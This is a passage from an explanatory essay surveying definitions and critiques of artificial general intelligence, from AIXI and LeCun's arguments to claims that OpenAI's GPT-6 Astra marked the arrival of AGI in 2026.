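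Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be far more extreme. For any computable rule of behaviour, they choose a machine that gives high initial probability to a "hell" environment, where an agent that breaks the rule never receives any reward again. An AIXI built on that machine obeys the rule as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because testing the belief would mean losing all future reward if the belief were true. If the rule is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

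It follows that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen scale. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, a notable concession since Hutter invented it.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" to guide the choice of a different one. One attempt looked for machines that other machines could imitate easily, but the calculation had no solution. Researchers could instead require a short interpreter on some standard machine, but they would then have to choose the standard.

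Another option is to make the agent explore more, so that it eventually corrects a bad starting point. This works in a limited sense, but the agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be disastrous. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much varied real-world data as possible. The resulting agent might be sensible, but this training wouldn't make the scale neutral.

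### An agent that leaves itself out

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI isn't, so none of them can include AIXI itself or accurately represent another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the world on the screen but doesn't live in it. AIXI could learn that an action is followed by low rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which events in the world change the way it makes decisions. A real AI system, by contrast, runs on a computer that someone can damage, reprogram or switch off.

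The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even when the reward copies the agent's last action, which is either 1 or 0. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule. The failure may not be serious. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence, and in environments without chance, rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem.

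A more successful approach uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It lets an agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this with a theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves as well as their surroundings. They prove that such agents can predict each other consistently, without an endless chain of guesses about each other's guesses.

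Including the agent in its own world also changes which action counts as best. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Under standard game theory, each should betray. An agent in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, so a scale repaired in this way assumes a disputed answer about what a perfect agent would do.

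These theories answer the objection that AIXI can't represent itself, but they still assume unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this leaves it unclear how reflective versions of AIXI would treat improvements to themselves.

### Whether all computable worlds matter

Someone who wants a machine to run a hospital has no obvious reason to care how it would perform in a vast number of imaginary environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Part of Legg and Hutter's choice is unavoidable, because weights over infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if nearly all of them are very small. But the weights don't have to depend on program length or halve with every additional bit.

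Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that generality makes sense only relative to a particular mix of tasks and a budget of time, memory and computing power. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can cost a system its status as an AGI. The Legg-Hutter score does specify a mix, and because it is an average with no pass mark, a small change in the weights can only change it slightly. Its lack of a budget is a bigger problem for anyone comparing real machines, since an agent that takes a century over each move can score as well as one that answers immediately. (Legg and Hutter also escape the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages that count every problem equally.)

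The best argument for averaging over a broad range of environments is that nobody knows in advance which problems will matter. A machine that does well in most simple environments and many complex ones would probably be useful in situations that no list of jobs or abilities covers. Some computable environments also contain other agents and reward cooperation, so the scale isn't designed to favour solitary problem-solving.

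Genewein and colleagues suggest that critics could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would make the score more relevant, but it would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Someone would also have to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

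## The view that general intelligence does not exist or is the wrong goal

All the definitions so far treat general intelligence as something that could exist and is worth trying to build. Some critics say human intelligence is specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for the target. Others think AGI would be a poor research goal even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

Neither view implies that machines will stay below human ability. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of the word "general". But he told James Manyika of Google in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

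### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's main argument is a thought experiment from a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut them and inserted a device that reconnected them in a fixed, random order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun says the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if this happened in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in an image tend to be related. The device would send signals from neighbouring points to distant parts of the cortex that have no connections to each other.

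He also counts the tasks a visual system might face. If each fibre is either on or off, recognising something means sorting every possible pattern into "yes" or "no". Two fibres have four patterns, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them. Three fibres have eight patterns and 2⁸ = 256 ways. With a million fibres, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

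Nobody has tried the operation, but researchers have tried something similar on computers. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) describes networks with local connections, like the visual cortex as LeCun describes it. Networks trained on ordinary photographs developed closure, the tendency to treat an incomplete outline as a whole shape, but a network trained on photographs whose pixels had been shuffled, in the same way each time, did not.

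A different kind of program can undo the shuffling. *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* reports that about a thousand images are enough to work out roughly where a thousand shuffled pixels belong. More recently, *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) tested a model on shuffled images of handwritten digits. The model scored a correlation of 0.995 on small patches and 0.947 on larger ones, where 1 would be perfect.

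If LeCun is right that the visual cortex can't find the pattern in scrambled images, these results support his argument, because they show that some other learners can. They also suggest that generality comes in degrees, since a learner without fixed local wiring can handle a wider range of inputs.

### Tasks that people learn badly

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, collects more examples, several of them from Chollet. Multiplying ten-digit numbers takes more working memory than people have. People also struggle to plan more than a few years ahead and can hardly deal with four-dimensional shapes. They are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of cities than the shortest. On the longest-route task, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited city.

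Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this definition, because existing narrow systems can guess passwords from the sound of typing or tell from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do either efficiently. He concludes that human-level AI would fall short of AGI, and that AGI would be the same thing as superintelligence.

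Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but few other people use the word that way. He also says that the debate about how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning a very fast transition. But a definition can't settle that debate. If AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, the open question is how long machines will take to get from human level to AGI.

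### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's other argument is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, usually credited to David Wolpert and William Macready. These mathematical results show that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counting equally.

For example, suppose you see whether a lamp is on or off on Monday and Tuesday and have to predict whether it will be on or off on Wednesday. There are eight possible histories for the three days. One learner predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite.

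| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| On | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. So is any other rule, because each combination of Monday and Tuesday is followed by "on" once and "off" once. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, so it would also be right half the time.

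LeCun takes the theorems to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so no intelligence can be completely general. But real-world problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Suppose that 40% of lamps stay on all week, 40% stay off all week, and the other six histories share the remaining 20% equally. The first learner is now right about 87% of the time and the second about 13%. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet argues that the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others. Yampolskiy also cites Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks do so well partly because physics favours simple patterns that they are good at learning.

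The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but still allows one that does well on nearly every problem anyone will meet. Such a learner would be general enough for most definitions of AGI.

LeCun partly answers this in the podcast by comparing what people can't perceive to heat, physicists' name for the energy in molecular motions that they don't track in detail. Those motions might have a strong structure that people aren't equipped to notice. Scrambled images also look like noise, though they contain everything that was in the original. So some of what people dismiss as noise may be learnable, which makes the optic nerve a better argument for LeCun's view than the theorem.

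### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on another podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the idea "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but he considered a system general if its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and today's large AI models both approximate this because they are approximate Turing machines.

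LeCun also said that people are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis countered that it was amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the brain is an approximate Turing machine and say it wouldn't matter much if it were, because people with limited time, memory and attention could still handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

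Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weaker of his two arguments. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns. His argument from invention is much better. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but it is hard to see how that range includes designing airliners. Someone with a scrambled optic nerve might never see properly but could, with help, write a program to unscramble the signal. LeCun's examples show that unaided people have serious limits, but they are weaker evidence of what people can or can't do with writing, mathematics and computers.

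Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. LeCun told Manyika that he objected only to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and that he would rather call advanced AI "artificial super intelligence" because that name implies nothing about human intelligence.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different goal. They say that a useful definition has to be feasible, meaning that a system could satisfy it in theory. It has to be internally consistent, so anything it calls general must really be general. And it has to be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that the main definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests:

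| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Main reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because finite resources can't produce strong performance in every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or better | Not feasible, because it demands performance on the tasks instead of the ability to adapt to them |
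| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis: nearly any mental task that people can do | Not consistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | Not consistent, because Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks |

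Some of these verdicts are harsh. Morris and colleagues ask for human-level performance on most tasks, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out. Replacing "general" with "as broad as a person" would resolve the complaint about consistency. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They think the belief that humans are general has led researchers to try to copy people, which they consider far too modest a goal.

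Their own goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills and tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's approach, but they reject his view that researchers should compare machines with people.

They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures than one that does only that, since training on one task can interfere with another. They also point out that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. But this example partly weakens their argument, because a model containing many specialists is still one system that handles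 many kinds of task.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined in their account of SAI, so they don't settle which tasks outside the human range count. They also don't specify how to measure speed. If one system masters a game in ten minutes by playing a million practice rounds, and another takes three hours but needs only twenty rounds, either could count as the faster learner. They don't list the tasks to average over either, although they criticise OpenAI's definition for the same gap. SAI is also a very demanding goal, because a system that could quickly learn to beat people at everything they do would count as an AGI under nearly all the definitions in the table.

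### AGI as a guiding goal for research

The other line of criticism doesn't depend on whether people are general. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that organising the field around AGI makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six "traps":

- **Illusion of consensus.** Everyone uses the same word, so they seem to agree about what they want.
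- **Bad science.** Vague goals lead to vague experiments, and researchers can interpret almost any result as progress.
- **Presumed neutrality.** Definitions such as universal intelligence look purely technical but contain judgments about which abilities are worth having.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers adopt. Chasing high benchmark scores is one example, and they worry that ARC has become another.
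- **Generality debt.** Developers use a system's supposed generality to put off decisions about what it is for.
- **Exclusion.** A few companies with huge computing budgets set the goals, with little input from other disciplines or from the people affected.

Generality debt is probably the most useful of these ideas. An engineer can test a bridge under the loads it is meant to carry, but nobody knows the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things machine-learning researchers mean by generality, including a variety of tasks, a variety of goals and success on unfamiliar data. A system could improve on one of these and get worse on another.

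They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and involving a wider group of people in choosing them. In practice, this could mean spreading computing power across several approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the term "AGI" makes existing problems worse, and they don't show that it causes them. Researchers chased benchmark scores long before most of them talked about AGI. If researchers insist on one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a good aim, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it even more.

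### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as an event. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb had immediate effects. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects.

They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world rather than the machine. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks reward systems that are good at benchmarks. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing its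 effect on the economy.

They also say that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. They expect that companies would still need decades to build products and reorganise work. They make a similar argument about risk, distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was an exception for a while, because a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights. But that consequence existed only because the two companies wrote it into the contract, and they later replaced it with fixed dates. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well.

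Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing as a reason to stop paying attention to general ability. Even if general ability rises steadily and no single level marks the point at which it affects everyone, people still need to know how high it is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They think AI systems might be able to speed up AI research without limit, and they want early warning of it, but they say definitions of AGI don't track this ability.

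Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, reaches a similar conclusion but is more worried about AI's dangers. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he doubts that AGI will be a single breakthrough, because AI abilities are so uneven, and says that AI may already have dangerous capabilities, so evaluators should test for those. Bengio also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he evidently still sees some use in measuring broad ability.

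### A contested and relative concept

Some critics doubt that better evidence will ever settle the meaning of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in art and politics. People keep disagreeing about these because the words express approval as well as describe. The paper tests the claim that current AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim passes only under definitions based on task performance. The claim fails under definitions based on psychological tests or learning efficiency, and there isn't enough evidence to judge it under economic ones.

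Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that the companies' definitions are political instruments, because each one draws attention to what the company sells. They note that the definition became a matter for a court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because he claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. They would treat AGI as a contested area of research, so that no company could announce that it had won.

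Majumdar makes this case mathematically, arguing that generality depends on the mix of tasks being considered. For example, a person might count as general on a mix of everyday tasks, but not if every task is to multiply ten-digit numbers.

Majumdar's stronger conclusion, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its AGI status, holds only for a system that is already at the limit, just as a tiny change to an exam could fail only a student who had barely passed. If an AGI may fail on up to 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 2%, adding a task that it always fails will disqualify it only if that task makes up more than about 3% of the new mix.

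Majumdar also proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This does not rule out proving that a particular system is one. Programmers can prove that particular programs sort lists correctly, even though no procedure can decide this for every possible program.

### What defenders of the goal say

Defenders can reply that a goal doesn't need a precise definition to be useful. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal didn't define its goal precisely, but it helped start the field of AI. Doctors have cured diseases without agreeing on exactly what health is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar view from the writer Jasmine Sun, who thinks AGI is better understood as an aspiration than as a technical milestone.

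Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the related reply that researchers should improve the definition instead of abandoning the goal. They concede that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they think the term AGI now has so much cultural baggage that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

AlphaFold is some evidence that a company can pursue a goal as vague as AGI and still work on narrow scientific problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example of the benefits of specialisation, but it came from Google DeepMind, which is firmly committed to AGI. This doesn't show that the commitment helped, and a laboratory devoted to biology might have done the same with enough money.

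The vagueness is more harmful when someone such as a judge, a regulator or a business partner has to decide something that depends on whether a system qualifies. The critics are then right to ask for a list of tasks, a comparison group and a budget.

Dropping the term AGI would still leave the question of how broad machine ability can become. LeCun wants machines that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and Yampolskiy worries about machines that can learn anything at all. Both can describe these machines without the term, and Epoch AI didn't need it to test models on the work of its own staff.

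## The view that AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think that AGI already exists and that most people are reluctant to admit it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued this about ChatGPT and its rivals in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), when those models still got simple sums wrong.

### Generality through language

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Unlike earlier machines, ENIAC could follow instructions with loops and conditions, so people could program it for many kinds of calculation. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose.

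They find five kinds of generality in language models: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the types of input they handle (such as text, images and sound), the languages they use, and the instructions they can follow. The last matters most to the argument. A user can describe a task that no developer thought of, and the model will attempt it without further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning. In one of their examples, a user defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "Give" and "take" are one such pair. Training a narrow system on more tasks doesn't give it this ability, because it can still do only what its engineers had in mind.

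Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He thinks language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in these models, although people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess. Once a model understands requests, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

People can ask the models for anything, but the result may not be good. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say the models performed competently at nearly any information task people can do, as long as someone can describe the task and measure the result. This seems too generous for 2023, since GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on the ten-domain test of mental abilities, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Morris and colleagues accepted that the models of that year were broad but rated them only Emerging AGI.

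According to the essay, fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. That may be true, but most definitions of AGI describe something between a model that makes simple arithmetic mistakes and one that never makes mistakes.

The essay gives four reasons why people resist the claim: distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. Only distrust of the tests is a direct argument against the claim, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly accept it, because developers may have tuned a model to the type of question on a test. Gary Marcus disputed the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, comparing the essay to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer.

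### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they start from how people judge intelligence in each other. People do this without first examining each other's brains. They look for breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each area.

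Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that models have reached the first two tiers and that few people ever reach the third, so if individual people have general intelligence, models do too.

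They have an answer to each of the usual objections:

- *Models make things up.* People have false memories and biases, and still make important contributions.
- *Models can't do everything.* No person can either. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't.
- *Models don't think like people.* The human brain is only one possible design for a mind.
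- *Models have no body.* Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.
- *Models don't act on their own.* Autonomy isn't part of intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent.
- *Models aren't reliable, quick to learn or original enough.* Companies ask for perfect reliability, instant learning and revolutionary discoveries because these are profitable. Nobody expects them from an individual person.
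- *Models only recombine patterns from their training data.* Critics who call models "stochastic parrots" infer that they must fail on truly new problems. But olympiad organisers write new problems every year, and models solve them. Bergen does concede that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

Most of these replies are good, especially the one about originality, since a test that nearly everyone fails can't be a test of human-level intelligence. The reply about learning is weaker. Nobody expects a new employee to learn instantly, but employers do expect one to remember on Tuesday what the boss explained on Monday. The Hawking example shows only that a mind can do without most movement, since he could still see and hear and had grown up with a healthy body.

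Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success on benchmarks isn't evidence of flexibility in the real world. The San Diego argument relies partly on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. GPT-4.5 succeeded 73% of the time in a 2025 study. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that Eugene Goostman, a much cruder chatbot, reportedly passed a version of the test by exploiting gullible judges.

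They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this kind of objection. They argued that if a system passes a test and critics still say it was built the wrong way, the critics should improve the test.

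Quattrociocchi and colleagues studied how people and models rate the reliability of news sources, and found that the two often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while models gave confident answers even when the researchers had told them that the evidence was uncertain. This is a difference in behaviour, so a better test could detect it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that recent writers have watered down the meaning of AGI. Economic definitions are not new, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people at industrial and military jobs. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition ignores how an agent gets its results. Their account of AI's mathematics is also out of date. They played down its solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of those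 problems were obscure. But in September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a well-known subject, can break down under an outside force.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He told them that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

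When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had been just as vague before the launch, when he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

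Jensen Huang was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. He cited four years of rapid progress at OpenAI and the NVIDIA hardware used to train the model, according to the Free Press Journal, and promised that another 400,000 NVIDIA chips would come online. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang's announcement was his second of the kind that year. In the first, TechSpot notes, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

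The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. Both also had products to sell, and nobody had to check their claims because no contract depended any more on whether AGI had arrived. A claim that the "AGI era" has begun is even harder to check than a claim that AGI exists. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) treats it as a claim about history, which people can judge only in retrospect.

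### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and stressed that the field has no generally accepted test. The table below shows eight of these tests and includes only results from Astra itself. "Untested" means no public result is known.

| Test | What the machine must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass as human in a text conversation | Untested |
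| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Untested |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Go into a stranger's home and make coffee | Untested |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree | Untested |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Not met |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to a series of computer-generated environments | Untested |
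| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do | Met, if the harness preserves its reasoning |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Do at least eight of ten set tasks | Untested |

Astra doesn't meet Nilsson's test, which covers human jobs in general, because it fell short on Epoch AI's office work. The one test it has met is ARC-AGI-3. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

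The AGI Society's evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. Astra would probably do at least as well as GPT-4.5 at passing for human, but newer models don't always beat older ones. Artificial Analysis, for instance, rated Astra below its predecessor on short professional tasks.

The Society itself warns against crediting one system with another's results. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, but the proof came out within days of Huang's post, which makes it easy to credit Astra with the whole achievement. If results from separate systems could count together, then Deep Blue, AlphaFold and a pocket calculator would together represent substantial progress towards general intelligence. Counting them together would be fair only if a single product could choose the right system for each job,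 and testers would then have to test that product.

### Verdicts under the earlier definitions

The definitions from earlier sections also give different verdicts on Astra:

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | The models of 2023 already qualified |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Models had reached the first two tiers by February 2026 |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | Undecided | There is no agreed list of tasks or pass mark |
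| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It requires full marks in ten domains, and GPT-5 got zero for storing memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | No verdict | Nobody has measured its ten faculties against a sample of people |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It doesn't outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | ARC-AGI-3 tests only some of the skills people can learn |
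| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | The scale has no threshold |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (superhuman adaptability) | No | It can't quickly learn to beat people at everything they do |
| Yampolskiy | No | It would have to learn anything that any agent can |

So OpenAI's president believes that the company has reached AGI, but Astra doesn't meet the definition in the company's own charter.

Others have suggested labels in between. Bauschard calls Astra "Proto-AGI" because it is a major advance in using computers and learning quickly but hasn't shown reliable ability across the whole range of ordinary life. Forrester, a consultancy, says that Astra meets the definition of "competent" AGI that Forrester published thirteen months earlier. That definition is at least a fixed standard, but competent AGI is only the first of Forrester's four stages, so readers may take "AGI" to mean something much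 more capable.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They divide the tasks by difficulty:

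- Four are tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults. The AI must follow a new film, understand a new novel, write an accurate short biography or obituary, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limits of the most capable people. They are to write a Pulitzer-quality book and an Oscar-quality screenplay, to make a Nobel-quality discovery, and to convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

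A panel of judges will decide. Developers can't split the work among ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to each task at reasonable cost.

The pass mark is very high for a test of human-level ability, since hardly anyone could reach it. A system that completed all the ordinary and expert tasks would have only six successes and would still need two from the hardest group. Passing would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but a machine could fail and still be as general as an ordinary adult.

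On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. AI is probably closest on the video games and the proofs. Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but those are simple grids, and the bet covers almost any new game. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result might also count as a Nobel-quality discovery if the judges accept mathematics and decide that people contributed little to the result.

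Marcus was otherwise fairly complimentary. He was pleased that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for years. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

### Creativity and continual learning

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is an experienced researcher, so he is holding Astra to a high standard. A machine that could do everything he can, only faster, would be AGI under most definitions based on human ability.

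It is also hard to say what would count as a creative spark. According to Bauschard, Demis Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. Passing that test would be very impressive, but almost every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed it.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, is a better objection because ordinary people do it all the time. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need it or whether writing things down was enough. Brockman said the important thing is that a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that it makes little difference whether the memories are in the network's connections or in a scratchpad. He is surprised by how far a scratchpad has taken current models. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the scratchpad a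 workaround for a missing ability.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

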